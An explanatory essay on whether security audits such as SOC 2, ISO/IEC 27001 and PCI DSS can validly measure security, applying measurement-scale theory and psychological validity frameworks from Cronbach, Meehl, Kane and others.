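# Validating audit results as measures of security and other abstract system properties

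## What an audit records, and what security is

An audit is a systematic, independent check of a system or organisation against stated criteria. Auditors have long checked company accounts and factories, and they now also check computer systems and the firms that run them. An audit produces a list of departures from the criteria, pass and fail marks, sometimes a grade, and often an opinion or certificate. Customers, regulators, insurers and investors then treat these results as a measure of something broader than what the auditor examined, most often security. A hospital that picks a records provider because it holds the right certificate is doing this, usually without noticing. Whether this is justified depends on how well audit results track the property, which is hard to establish because nobody can observe the property itself.

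### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* in May 2026. It describes an audit as a documented process in which someone independent gathers objective evidence and determines how far the organisation meets the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements, which can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. The scope sets which sites, departments and processes the audit covers, and over what period. Evidence is any verifiable record, statement of fact or other information relevant to the criteria. To check whether a firm closes the accounts of departing staff, for example, an auditor might take 25 former employees' names from the personnel files and look for them in the login system. In the 2018 edition, ISO advised auditors to generally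 rely on samples because an audit has limited time and money.

In ISO's usage, a finding is the result of comparing evidence with a criterion, whether that result is good or bad. Working auditors mostly use the word for a single recorded departure from the criteria, usually with a severity grade. The narrower sense is the one that matters for metrics, because people count these findings. The auditor draws a conclusion from the findings as a whole. Accountants call their conclusion an opinion, and a certification body issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

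Most security audits check controls, which are safeguards such as a limit on who can open a database, a routine for installing patches (vendor fixes for known flaws), or a nightly backup.

An audit result is an auditor's judgement, and an audit log can be evidence for it. Audit logs, also called audit trails, are the running records that computers keep of who signed in and which files changed. An auditor might take a month of these records and conclude that nobody at the firm reviewed the log in March, although the firm's policy requires a weekly review.

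ISO also sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit an organisation checks itself, in a second-party audit a customer checks a supplier, and in a third-party audit an outside body checks the organisation, for certification or because a statute requires it. The best-known security schemes rely mainly on third-party audits, and in nearly all of these schemes the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor.

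### Seven kinds of audit

SOC 2 is the usual American audit of firms that hold or process other people's data, such as cloud-storage and payroll providers. Licensed accountants perform it using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the provider pays. A "type 2" report covers a period rather than a single date. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the report's parts: a description of the system, a written assertion by management, and the accountant's opinion, with the tests and their results. Only the provider and parties who know the system well enough, such as customers and regulators, may use the report. AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2023) explains that providers can freely give everyone else a less detailed SOC 3 report.

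ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to handle its security risks. ISO writes the standard but does not certify anyone, as its *How to verify an accredited certification* stresses. Outside certification bodies do that for a fee from the organisation, and national accreditation bodies vouch for the certifiers. Certificates run on a three-year cycle with an audit every year, according to *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System* by the certification body NSF. Anyone can look up an accredited certificate in a public database, but the audit findings normally stay private. The certificates carry no score. The one TÜV SÜD (2025) issued to DIN, the German standards institute, gives the institute's name, the standard, the dates and the scope, in this case the development, operation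 and support of certain digital platforms.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every business that processes payment cards, and the council that maintains it was set up by the big card brands. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) describes how merchants proved compliance at that time. All merchants filled in a self-assessment questionnaire and passed a quarterly remote scan by an approved vendor. Every merchant with more than six million transactions a year also needed an on-site audit, but smaller merchants did not always need one. Merchants paid for the scans, and the services that the researchers tried charged from $250 to $2,995 a year. Merchants sent the reports to their bank, and the public saw at most a badge.

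The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, created a different kind of control audit. At larger listed companies, the accountant who audits the accounts also gives an opinion on the controls over financial reporting, including computer controls such as limits on who can alter the ledger. The company pays for the audit and publishes the opinion in its annual report, along with any "material weakness", the most serious grade of finding. The audit is meant to ensure that the accounts are reliable, so it considers security only where it affects the figures.

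Common Criteria certifies products, such as smartcards and operating systems, not organisations. The vendor chooses the requirements its product must meet, usually from a template for that type of product (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023, *sec-certs*). An accredited laboratory evaluates the product against these requirements, and a national scheme issues a certificate with an assurance level that indicates how thorough the evaluation was. The process takes months or years and can cost the vendor hundreds of thousands of dollars. Much of the paperwork is public: the certificate, a report on the evaluation, and the vendor's statement of what the product should withstand.

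A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often holds money directly, so a flaw can be worth millions to whoever finds it first. Developers pay specialist firms to review the code before launch. No licence or common standard governs the work. Many of the firms' reports are public and list each finding, its severity and whether the developers fixed it.

AI audits have no standard form. Consultancies, accountants, academic groups and government institutes all do work called AI auditing, funded sometimes by the developer and sometimes by taxpayers, and the published results range from a full report to a paragraph in the developer's own documents. Accountants are moving into the field. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports on a new certification from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that covers the business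 risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA has also drafted a revision of the SOC 2 criteria that, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, would add points on prompt manipulation (inputs that trick a model), data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) and model monitoring.

### Why nobody can observe security directly

Security is a construct like intelligence, an abstract property that people have to infer from what they can observe. In the IBM research report *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications*, Julisch (2009) calls security an "abstract system property" and approaches it through the losses that occur when it is missing.

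Calling a system "secure" is incomplete without naming an attacker, a goal and a setting. A clinic's booking system may withstand a bored teenager but not a foreign intelligence service. It may also keep every patient record secret but go down for a week, which meets the goal of confidentiality but stops the clinic from seeing patients. Jansen (2009), in *Directions in Security Metrics Research*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that the same platform, with equally sensitive data, may be adequate for one organisation and inadequate for another. The two face different threats and tolerate different risks.

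Security is also a property of the whole system. Jansen notes that a concrete block is far easier to test than a wall, because the wall's mortar, reinforcement and height matter too. Connecting two systems that evaluators judge secure can create an insecure one. The number of possible pairwise interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of components, from 45 for ten components to 4,950 for a hundred. Nobody has found a general way to work out the security of the whole from the measured security of the parts.

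An observer can see some failures of security but not security itself. A year without a known break-in could mean that the system is strong, that it is weak but nobody attacked it, or that nobody noticed the intruders. Julisch cites an estimate that only about 10% of incidents ever become known. That figure is old and must have been rough to begin with, but even with a much higher detection rate, a year without a known break-in would be ambiguous.

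Counts of warning signs, such as virus alerts, do not reliably measure security. Jansen observes that if antivirus software catches more viruses this month, attackers may have become more active, the software may have improved, or another defence may have stopped working. Julisch finds a dilemma in the same example. The number of alerts in the wild depends on how productive virus writers are, so it can change even when the system does not. An analyst can fix the level of attack in a laboratory, but a badly defended machine can then score well because the attack was mild.

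An audit can also miss flaws that are present but discovered only later. Jansen argues that a first assessment will usually look too favourable in hindsight, since later attacks on the same system or similar ones expose weaknesses that no one had imagined.

### Compliance, security and risk

People often use these words interchangeably. Julisch separates them with a formula for the loss that a system's owner should expect from security incidents over a fixed period:

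expected loss = value × expected malice × vulnerability

Value is the worst loss that the owner could suffer. Expected malice is a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the possible damage attackers would choose to inflict, so that a hobbyist who breaks in for the thrill counts for little. Vulnerability is a sum over all the flaws that the system might have:

vulnerability = Σ P(V) × V<sub>p</sub> × (1 − V<sub>d</sub>)

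Here P(V) is the probability that flaw V is present, V<sub>p</sub> is the share of the system's value that it exposes, and V<sub>d</sub> is how hard it is to exploit, so 1 − V<sub>d</sub> is the share of attackers with enough skill to exploit it. Suppose a system has two possible flaws. The first is present half the time, exposes 10% of the value and can be exploited by 20% of attackers, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. The second is present only a tenth of the time, but it exposes all of the value and half of attackers can exploit it, so it contributes 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times as much. If the system is worth €1 million and the expected malice is 0.5, the expected loss is €1 million × 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.05) = €30,000.

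Risk in this scheme is the product of all the factors, though ISO's own definition is broader and includes good surprises as well as bad. Security is the inverse of the last factor alone. If the owner deletes half the data, by value, the expected loss falls to €15,000 and the risk halves, but the system is as easy to break into as before. Julisch recommends deleting data that a firm does not need as the most predictable way to cut losses.

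The formula does not include compliance, which is the extent to which a system meets a list of requirements. A control on that list affects security only if it makes some flaw rarer, less damaging or harder to exploit. Julisch's example is the percentage of departments that use symmetric cryptography, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. A firm can score 100% while leaving its keys unprotected, or 0% because it uses another sound kind of cryptography. The percentage is a fair measure of compliance with a rule about symmetric cryptography, but it has almost no bearing on security.

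The same gap exists between two uses of the word "effectiveness". Jansen distinguishes correctness, whether a security mechanism does what its designers specified, from effectiveness, whether it withstands attack. When a SOC 2 auditor writes "operating effectiveness", it means that the controls worked well enough over the period to give reasonable assurance that the provider kept its own service commitments. A customer would be wrong to take this to mean that the controls withstood attack.

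Julisch's formula covers only single-step attacks, though real intruders chain several flaws together, and it treats an attacker's skill and malice as unrelated. It also separates security from the attacker less fully than Julisch intends, because it measures a flaw's difficulty as the share of attackers who are less skilled than the weakest one able to exploit it. Suppose there are ten attackers and the best five can exploit a certain flaw, which gives 1 − V<sub>d</sub> = 0.5. If ten beginners who can't exploit the flaw join them, the term drops to 0.25 and the system counts as less vulnerable, although it hasn't changed.

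### A firm that is "92% secure"

Suppose an accountant tests 100 controls at a firm that runs payroll for other companies, and 92 pass. The firm's sales department, without the accountant's involvement, then calls the firm "92% secure". That figure comes from a metric, a rule that turns observations into a number meant to represent a construct, here security. The audit supports a much narrower claim, that 92 of these 100 controls met the criteria, within this scope and period and on the evidence the accountant examined.

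1. The marks are correct, and another competent auditor would have given the same ones. Agreement of this kind is among the aims of ISO's auditing principles, but stating an aim does not achieve it. Sampling alone leaves room for error. If 900 people have left the firm and 18 of their accounts are still open, a random sample of 25 will contain none of the 18 about 60% of the time, and the control will pass.

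2. The 100 controls cover what matters. In a SOC 2 report that OneTrust (2025), a software company, posted online, the auditor leaves it to management to select the applicable criteria, state the controls and identify the risks. Management may also leave the controls of its own suppliers out of the audit, so the company that hosts the payroll database might not figure in the 100 at all. And the list changes. The revision that Umesh describes would merge overlapping criteria for audits that start on or after 31 December 2027. If the firm then folded its eight failing controls into four, its score would rise to about 96% without a change to a single computer.

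3. All controls weigh the same. The eight failures might be eight missing signatures on training forms, or one of them might be an administrator's account that opens with a password alone. Julisch calls it a "meaningless exercise" to add up vulnerabilities that differ in severity or in ease of exploitation, and a count of failed controls is a sum of that sort.

4. The parts add up to the whole. An intruder may need only one way in, however many others the firm has closed. Two small failures may also be worse together than apart: a forgotten account does more harm when nobody reads the login records.

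5. A control that passes also hinders attackers. The firm may review its firewall rules every quarter, exactly as its policy demands, and approve the same bad rule each time.

6. The result still holds. A type 2 report describes a period that is already over when the customer reads it, and the firm has installed new software since.

7. The percentage behaves like a quantity, so that 96% is as far above 92% as 92% is above 88%, and 0% means no security at all. Whether security can sit on a scale of that kind is a dispute of its own.

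8. The number answers the reader's question. A customer who is about to hand over the salaries and bank details of 5,000 employees wants to know about risk, which depends on what those records are worth and who is after them. Another customer might store nothing there but the canteen rota, and could sensibly accept the same 92 passes and eight failures.

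## Whether security can be placed on a scale

When an accountant passes 92 of a payroll firm's 100 controls, the count is clear, but treating it as an amount of security can be disputed. Whether it makes sense to average the 92 with other scores, subtract last year's figure from it, or compare it with another firm's 96 depends on the kind of scale it belongs to.

### Four kinds of scale

The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. NIST's *Metrics and Measures*, a guide to measuring software, explains it mostly with examples from outside computing. A nominal scale sorts things into classes, as country codes do. An ordinal scale also puts the classes in order. The Mohs scale of hardness runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, but its steps are uneven, because diamond is four times as hard as corundum, only one step below it. An interval scale has equal steps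 but an arbitrary zero. Dates are an example, since subtracting 4 July 1776 from 23 December 1805 gives 10,763 days, but adding the two dates is meaningless. A ratio scale has equal steps and a real zero, so 20 kelvin is twice as hot as 10 kelvin, though 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

Audits produce data of all four kinds.

| Scale | Example from an audit | What a reader may do with the data |
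|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Type of finding: access, backup, training | Count each type and find the commonest |
| Ordinal | Severity: minor, major, critical | Also rank, and take the middle value |
| Interval | Date on which the auditor tested a control | Also subtract and average |
| Ratio | Days that a former employee's account stayed open | Also add, and say "twice as long" |

Most of the trouble comes from severity grades, which auditors often write as 1, 2 and 3 for minor, major and critical. Jansen warns that the gaps between such numbers probably mean nothing, because the evaluator judged only the order. The auditor could just as well have written 1, 2 and 50. If one firm has two major findings and another has one minor and one critical, both average 2 under the 1-2-3 numbering, but the second firm averages 25.5 if critical is 50. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that changes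 when the grades are renumbered in the same order.

The payroll firm's 92% is on a ratio scale when it measures the share of controls passed, so it is exactly twice 46%. When it is used as a proxy for security, it is ordinal at best, and even that requires evidence that firms with higher pass rates are harder to break into.

### One critical finding against six minor ones

Firm A has one critical finding and firm B has six minor ones. A customer who wants a single score might assign 5 points to a critical finding and 1 to a minor one. Firm A then scores 5 and firm B scores 6, so B looks worse. If the customer assigns 10 points to a critical finding instead, A scores 10 and B still scores 6, so A looks worse. Both weightings count a critical finding as worse than a minor one, and the audit results are the same, so the ranking depends on the choice of weights. It reverses once a critical finding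 counts for more than six minor ones.

Some comparisons survive any reasonable choice of weights. With C critical findings, M minor ones, and weights w<sub>c</sub> and w<sub>m</sub>, the score is

w<sub>c</sub>C + w<sub>m</sub>M = (w<sub>c</sub> − w<sub>m</sub>)C + w<sub>m</sub>(C + M)

As long as a critical finding weighs more than a minor one, both multipliers on the right are positive, so a firm with more critical findings and more findings in total scores worse whatever the exact weights. A third firm with two critical and six minor findings would rank below both A and B. Firm A has more critical findings than B, but B has more findings overall, so we can't tell which is worse from the severity grades alone.

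The same difficulty affects the most widely used severity score for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and a matching label, such as "medium" for 4.0 to 6.9 and "critical" from 9.0 up (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025). The inputs are mostly ordered categories with numbers attached. *From Description to Score* (2025) gives the weights for how an attacker reaches the flaw: 0.85 for a remote attack and 0.20 for one that needs physical access. Few people would dispute the order, but the categories give no basis for making one weight 4.25 times the other. Broadband Library's *Why Most People Are Bad at Metrics* criticizes vendors for selling dashboards that add and multiply CVSS scores, because a 10 is worse than a 5 but not twice as bad. According to Jansen, the first version of CVSS was revised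 because its formula gave the same score to many flaws that clearly differed in severity.

Ordinal data can sometimes be converted to a scale with meaningful intervals. NIST's guide gives the example of an uncalibrated thermometer with an uneven readout, which shows only which of two things is hotter until someone runs experiments to convert its marks into kelvin. Jansen finds some hope in the history of temperature, which began as a comparison of warmer and colder. Auditors could calibrate severity grades in a similar way if they had records of losses. For example, if records showed that a critical finding leads to ten times the losses of a minor one, that would justify giving it ten times the weight. Without such records, the weight is an opinion, though it may be a good one.

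### When an order is enough

Julisch sets three requirements for a security metric. Validity means that the more vulnerable of two systems always gets the lower score. Accuracy means that the reported value is close to the true value of what the metric is meant to count, so a scanner that reports 40 flaws in a system with 60 is inaccurate. Precision means that repeated measurements of an unchanged system agree.

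This definition of validity asks for an order and nothing more. For some decisions that is enough: a customer choosing between two providers only needs to know which is more secure. Other decisions need more, including one that Julisch works through. A manager has to divide a security budget between two systems. Julisch assumes that the malice a system attracts grows in proportion to its value, and that vulnerability falls in inverse proportion to spending, so that doubling the money halves the vulnerability. The smallest total loss then comes from giving the first system

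budget ÷ (1 + value of second system ÷ value of first system)

With €90,000 to spend on systems worth €1 million and €2 million, the first gets €30,000.

Now suppose vulnerability falls with the square of spending, so doubling spending cuts it to a quarter. More spending still means less vulnerability, and the order of the systems stays the same. But the best share for the first system rises to about €34,800. A manager who knows only the order can't tell which of the two splits is right.

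Julisch doubts that most published metrics meet even the weaker standard, and would call many of them "security statistics" instead. He cites evidence that the share of a firm's systems patched within a week matters more for security than the average time the firm takes to install a patch. Both sound like good measures, and their definitions alone could not have shown which matters more.

### Why controls do not add up

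A pass rate treats each control as adding a little to a total, but an attacker can exploit a single weakness regardless of that total. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) quotes a security textbook's "Principle of Easiest Penetration", which states that a defender must expect an intruder to use any available way in.

Suppose a system has ten entrances. Nine have good controls, and an intruder has a 1% chance of getting through each. The tenth is a forgotten test server, where the chance is 90%. The entrances stop 90% of attempts on average, a respectable score, but an intruder who tries all ten has about a 91% chance of getting in, if the attempts are independent. Making the nine good entrances perfect would raise the average to 91% but still leave the intruder a 90% chance. Bringing only the test server up to the standard of the others would cut the intruder's chance to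 just under 10%.

Controls that stand one behind another combine in a different way. If an intruder must get past three layers and each independently stops 90% of attempts, one intruder in a thousand gets through. If all three layers rely on the same administrator's password and one intruder in ten can steal it, one in ten gets through. An audit report could show the same three passing results in both cases. To combine the results correctly, an analyst needs to know how the parts of the system connect, which a list of findings seldom includes.

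Julisch's formula for expected loss also adds flaws together, so the expected loss can exceed the worst loss the owner can suffer. If two flaws are certainly present and each exposes everything to every attacker, vulnerability comes to 2. If attackers are also as malicious as possible, the expected loss is twice the worst possible loss. Closing one flaw halves the figure, though an intruder can still take everything through the other.

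*How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?* (Longueira-Romero, Iglesias and colleagues, 2021) describes a scale called the rav, which comes from an open-source manual for security testing. A score of 100 means that controls and exposure are in balance. A higher score is a warning, because surplus controls make a system more complex and harder to maintain.

The weakest-link argument can overstate the risk to a firm that attracts only casual attackers. Real intruders have limited time and knowledge, and an open entrance that nobody finds causes no loss. Herley points out that much of what can happen never does. The average is still the wrong summary of a system's security.

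### Measuring or forecasting

David Flater, a colleague of Jansen's at NIST, thinks that people looking for a scale are asking the wrong question. In *Mostly sunny with a chance of cyber* (2016), he argues that 5 kg means five times a standard unit, but vulnerability has no such unit. Two known flaws are not twice as bad as one, and any count above zero just means that the owner has something to fix. Buyers want to know how many flaws people will discover or exploit in future and how serious those will be, which calls for a forecast.

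Software security is hard to forecast because small, overlooked details often cause the emergencies. A meteorologist, by contrast, can miss many small details and still predict a hurricane days ahead, because known physics limits their effects. One of Flater's examples is a processor instruction that Intel implemented slightly differently from AMD, which made it possible to break out of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that should keep its user isolated from the real one). Flater considers it an untested hypothesis that closing the 10 or 25 best-known routes of attack would reduce successful attacks at all, since attackers might switch to lesser-known ones. Flater suspects that the best available predictors of security for well-made systems may be plain ones such as size, complexity and how easily outsiders can inspect the code.

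Two years later, Flater turned the criticism into a procedure in two articles for the magazine *IT Professional*. Flater (2018), in *Bad security metrics*, observes that few security metrics predict well enough for the ways people use them. Basic measurement theory can help analysts dismiss intrinsically weak metrics before anyone spends much money on them. The companion article, *Bad Security Metrics Part 2* (2018), presents solutions meant to strengthen metrics until they offer "moderate but verifiable value", which is much less than people usually claim for a security score.

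Scale theory does make some weak metrics easy to spot. A dashboard total of severity grades, for example, adds ordinal numbers. Such a total might still roughly predict breaches, just as average exam grades help to predict how students will do later, though those grades are arguably ordinal too. Its defenders would then have to rely entirely on its record of prediction, because they could not justify the addition itself. The number of days that critical flaws stay open might be a better metric, because days are a real unit and a researcher can check whether firms with longer delays suffer more break-ins.

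### What a quiet year proves

Herley's objection starts from the fact that people can observe failures of security but not security itself. A breach shows that a firm is insecure, but no number of years without one can show that it is secure, because a successful attack may come tomorrow. For the same reason, the claim that a firm is insecure can't be refuted unless it includes a deadline. Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and a critic could still insist that someone would eventually guess it.

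The argument applies to audit criteria. A researcher could refute the claim that a control is necessary only by finding a firm that is secure without it, and nobody can identify such a firm. A breach at a fully compliant firm does refute the claim that the criteria are sufficient, and the usual response is to add another one. Controls can therefore be added after new attacks, but no observation can show that one is unnecessary and should be removed. Herley illustrates the result with the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone who follows it for 100 accounts with reasonably strong passwords has to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

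It also means nobody can rank the controls, and a weighting scheme requires a ranking. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed widely on which advice to ordinary users matters most.

Fewer break-ins at firms that have a control than at firms that lack it would support the weaker claim that the control improves security. But finding no difference would not refute that claim. Similarly, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier way in, or the attack may affect so few users, for instance one in a million per year, that a study would need millions of users over several years. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which a lack of difference would count against the control.

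Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reject Herley's use of falsification as the standard. In their view, philosophers of science have largely moved on from it, and working scientists rely on models, explanations of mechanisms and statistics. Security researchers already use these methods, so the useful question is why the results have been so unsatisfactory.

They have a point, because evidence can count against a claim without refuting it. Suppose that half of all firms are weak, with a 10% chance of a known breach each year, and half are strong, with a 2% chance. After one quiet year, the probability that a given firm is strong rises from 50% to 52%. After ten quiet years it reaches 70%, provided that neither the firm nor its attackers have changed. Herley is right that a single firm's clean record proves very little. But with 1,000 firms of each kind, a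 researcher should see about 100 breaches a year among the weak and 20 among the strong, a difference that is easy to detect. Statistics on many firms can therefore test a metric even though a single firm's history cannot.

### Narrower claims

Researchers rarely ran such tests in the first decades of the field. Vilhelm Verendel's survey, *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), classified a large part of the work published between 1981 and 2008 by its assumptions and type of validation. It found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". A comment on the survey at the time predicted, roughly correctly, that a repeat in 2019 would find many more papers but no firm conclusion. Longueira-Romero and colleagues collected 531 metrics in 2021 and kept 169 that could apply to embedded systems, the small computers inside cars and other machines. They also cite an earlier finding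 that hardly any security indicator has solid theory or data to support its claimed link to security.

Longueira-Romero and colleagues also report that the researcher Reijo Savola drew 19 criteria for a good metric from surveys and interviews with 141 experts. Savola concluded that no metric could meet them all, so security as a whole cannot be measured. This is weak support for that conclusion, since few measures of anything would meet 19 criteria at once.

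Verendel did not reject quantification in principle, and the most sensible reply to the survey accepts its findings and sets a more modest goal for measurement. Shostack, in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, compares security with health. No number captures a person's health, yet doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. Shostack suggests replacing "security" with something more specific, such as the confidentiality of information, and asking whether numbers help people improve it. According to *SYMBALS*, a paper on methods for literature reviews, some researchers go further and hold that the benefit of analysing risk is what analysts learn while doing it, whatever the final number.

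One modest option is just to rank systems. Jansen describes work at Carnegie Mellon University on a program's "attack surface", the ways in which someone could enter and attack it. The researchers measure it along three dimensions: the program's functions, its communication channels and the data it accepts. If a new version is smaller on all three, analysts can conclude that it has the smaller attack surface without weighing one dimension against another. They can then test whether it is also more secure, which is a separate question.

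Another option is to specify the attacker, which may make even a ratio scale possible. A random password of eight lowercase letters has 676 times as many possibilities as one of six. An attacker who has stolen a retailer's file of scrambled passwords and can test a billion guesses a second needs at most a third of a second for the shorter password and three and a half minutes for the longer one. But the two are equally weak against an attacker who phones the help desk and persuades a clerk to reset the account. Herley likewise argues that guess-resistance is a sound quantity but affects outcomes only if the attacker tries to guess the password.

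Herley also grants that probabilities become very useful once an analyst assumes attackers with realistic skills, knowledge and costs. The payroll firm's customer could ask how likely an outsider with one ordinary employee's stolen password is to reach the salary records within five working days. A probability has a real zero, so 10% is twice 5%. Professional testers could estimate it by attempting the attack. If 2 of 20 independent attempts succeeded, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. Jansen warns that such tests depend on the tester's talent and that another tester may get a different result. The estimate also covers only this kind of attacker. Flater calls any probability for attacks that nobody has yet imagined "an arbitrarily chosen safety margin".

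The customer could still use the estimate to compare two payroll firms if the same testers attacked both under the same conditions. If 2 of 20 attempts succeeded at one firm and 15 of 20 at the other, a customer who worries about stolen passwords would have little trouble choosing the first.

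## What evidence would validate an audit-based metric

Few customers can hire testers to attack two payroll firms twenty times each. Most have only the audit results and need to know whether these can substitute for such tests. Psychologists have worked on the same kind of problem for more than a century, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. Most of the theory of validity comes from their work.

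### Validity when no criterion is good enough

The simplest way to check a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an independent measure of whatever the tester wants to predict. An employer can give applicants a block puzzle and later correlate their scores with their output on the assembly line. The employer doesn't need to know whether the puzzle measures dexterity or patience. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which no available criterion adequately defines the quality the test is supposed to measure.

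"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The researcher therefore looks for results that would differ depending on which trait the test measures. The scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, a pattern that anxiety explains better than ambition does.

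Such predictions come from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable things. A small network for security might include the claims that, among equally attractive targets, intruders get into the more secure ones less often; that skilled testers need longer to break into them; that security declines when a firm stops patching; and that security has little to do with how elegantly the firm writes its policies. Each of these gives a prediction about audit results. People also have to agree on the network. If an auditor counts quick recovery from an attack as part of security and a customer means only the secrecy of salary records, a study of recovery times may convince the auditor but not the customer.

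Suppose a study finds that firms which fail an audit suffer no more breaches than firms which pass. The audit may not measure security, the assumed link between security and breaches may be wrong if attackers choose targets for their value and largely ignore defences, or the study may be poor if firms concealed most of their breaches. Researchers are free to pursue whichever explanation looks most promising. For practical use, Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test, and its scores are at best suggestions to confirm by other means until its predictions hold up.

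They also warn that the criterion used to validate a test may be no better than the test itself. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955 psychologists trusted the scale more than the teachers. If three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists looked for what had distorted the teachers' view or held back the child's work. Breach records could serve as a first criterion for audits, as teachers' judgements did for Binet's scale. They are good enough to start with, though better measures may later show where they mislead.

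### Validity as an argument

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A SOC 2 report could be good evidence that a provider keeps its commitments but poor evidence that an intruder would fail to break in, so we can only ask whether SOC 2 is valid for a particular inference. Julisch, by contrast, treats validity as a property of the metric itself.

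Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to dividing validity into content, criterion and construct types that could substitute for one another. Under that division, a certification body could show that its checklist covers the right topics without checking whether certified firms are harder to attack. Messick combined all the evidence under one concept of validity, which also includes the social consequences of using the scores.

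A unified concept of validity is hard to apply unless it is broken into steps. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes writing out the claims that people base on a score as a chain of inferences, then judging whether each is plausible. The usual steps are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. At the payroll firm, scoring goes from the login records of 25 former employees to a pass. Generalisation goes from those 25 to all 900 people who have left, and from the days of the audit to the rest of the year. Extrapolation goes from well-run controls to how the firm would fare against an intruder. The decision to sign the contract then depends on what the salary records are worth and what other providers offer. Good evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence at another, and auditing rules deal mostly with scoring and generalisation.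 Chatterji, in *Understanding validity and fairness issues in high stakes*, recommends Kane's approach for decisions such as certifying teachers, perhaps the closest equivalent in education to certifying a firm.

Computer scientists took up these ideas slowly. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, searched a large index of the computing literature and found only 109 references containing the phrase "construct validity", many of which used it in passing. Many validation criteria are now available; the blog post *How to validate software measures* lists 47 that a systematic review found in work on software metrics.

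### Whether security has to cause the score

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that this tradition made validity far too complicated. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer is valid because heat expands the mercury. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute affects the score rather than how it relates to other attributes.

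This definition is awkward for audits of controls, because controls cause security rather than result from it. A patching routine, for example, makes a system harder to break into. By this standard, the share of controls passed is a predictor of security and not a measurement of it, just as the number of radiators turned on might predict a house's temperature quite well without measuring it. An attempted break-in is closer to a measurement, because the system's resistance is what stops the tester. A single finding is also closer to a measurement of the fault it describes, because an account that is still open leads the auditor to record an open account.

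The condition that the attribute must exist is also hard to meet. Security may not be a single attribute when no attacker is specified, but resistance to an outsider with one employee's stolen password plausibly is.

A good predictor of security may be enough for a customer choosing between two providers. Whether the audited features improve security matters more when the providers know how the customer chooses, because they can add features that satisfy the audit without making the system more secure.

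### Five sources of evidence

The usual reference on validation is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). Its joint publishers are the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). A committee is in charge of revising this edition (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). The *Standards* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and sort the evidence into five sources. *Comparison of Two Approaches to Interpretive Use Arguments* presents these five sources and Kane's chain as alternative ways to lay out the same argument.

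**Content.** An audit, like a psychological test, can leave out part of what it is meant to measure or be affected by something else. An anxiety test that covers only physical reactions has the first fault, and a reading test has the second if children score higher because they already know the subject of the passage. To look for these faults at the payroll firm, experts could list the ways salary records might leak and match the 100 controls to the list. If 40 controls concern policy documents and none concerns the company that hosts the database, the score gives too much weight to the documents and leaves out the host. AERA, APA and NCME want test developers to report how they chose such experts, whether the experts worked independently and how far they agreed. Security experts may agree little, judging by the survey of 231 experts that Herley cites.

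**Response processes** in an exam include the candidate's thinking and the examiner's, which should not be influenced by neat handwriting. Researchers could give one group of auditors a firm's evidence in a polished folder and another group the same evidence as raw computer files. Any consistent difference in marks would come from the presentation. The firm's behaviour matters too. If it closes former employees' accounts within a day during the month before the audit but takes six weeks at other times, its pass reflects preparation for the audit.

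**Internal structure.** Using a single security score assumes that the parts of the audit reflect something general, such as careful management. If they do, firms that do well on access limits should also tend to do well on backups. If the marks fall into unrelated groups, separate scores would be more informative than a total. However, Cronbach and Meehl point out that agreement between the parts can lower validity. Ten controls that all concern the same password policy will agree almost perfectly, but they cover only one way into the system. If controls cause security rather than reflect it, they need not correlate at all.

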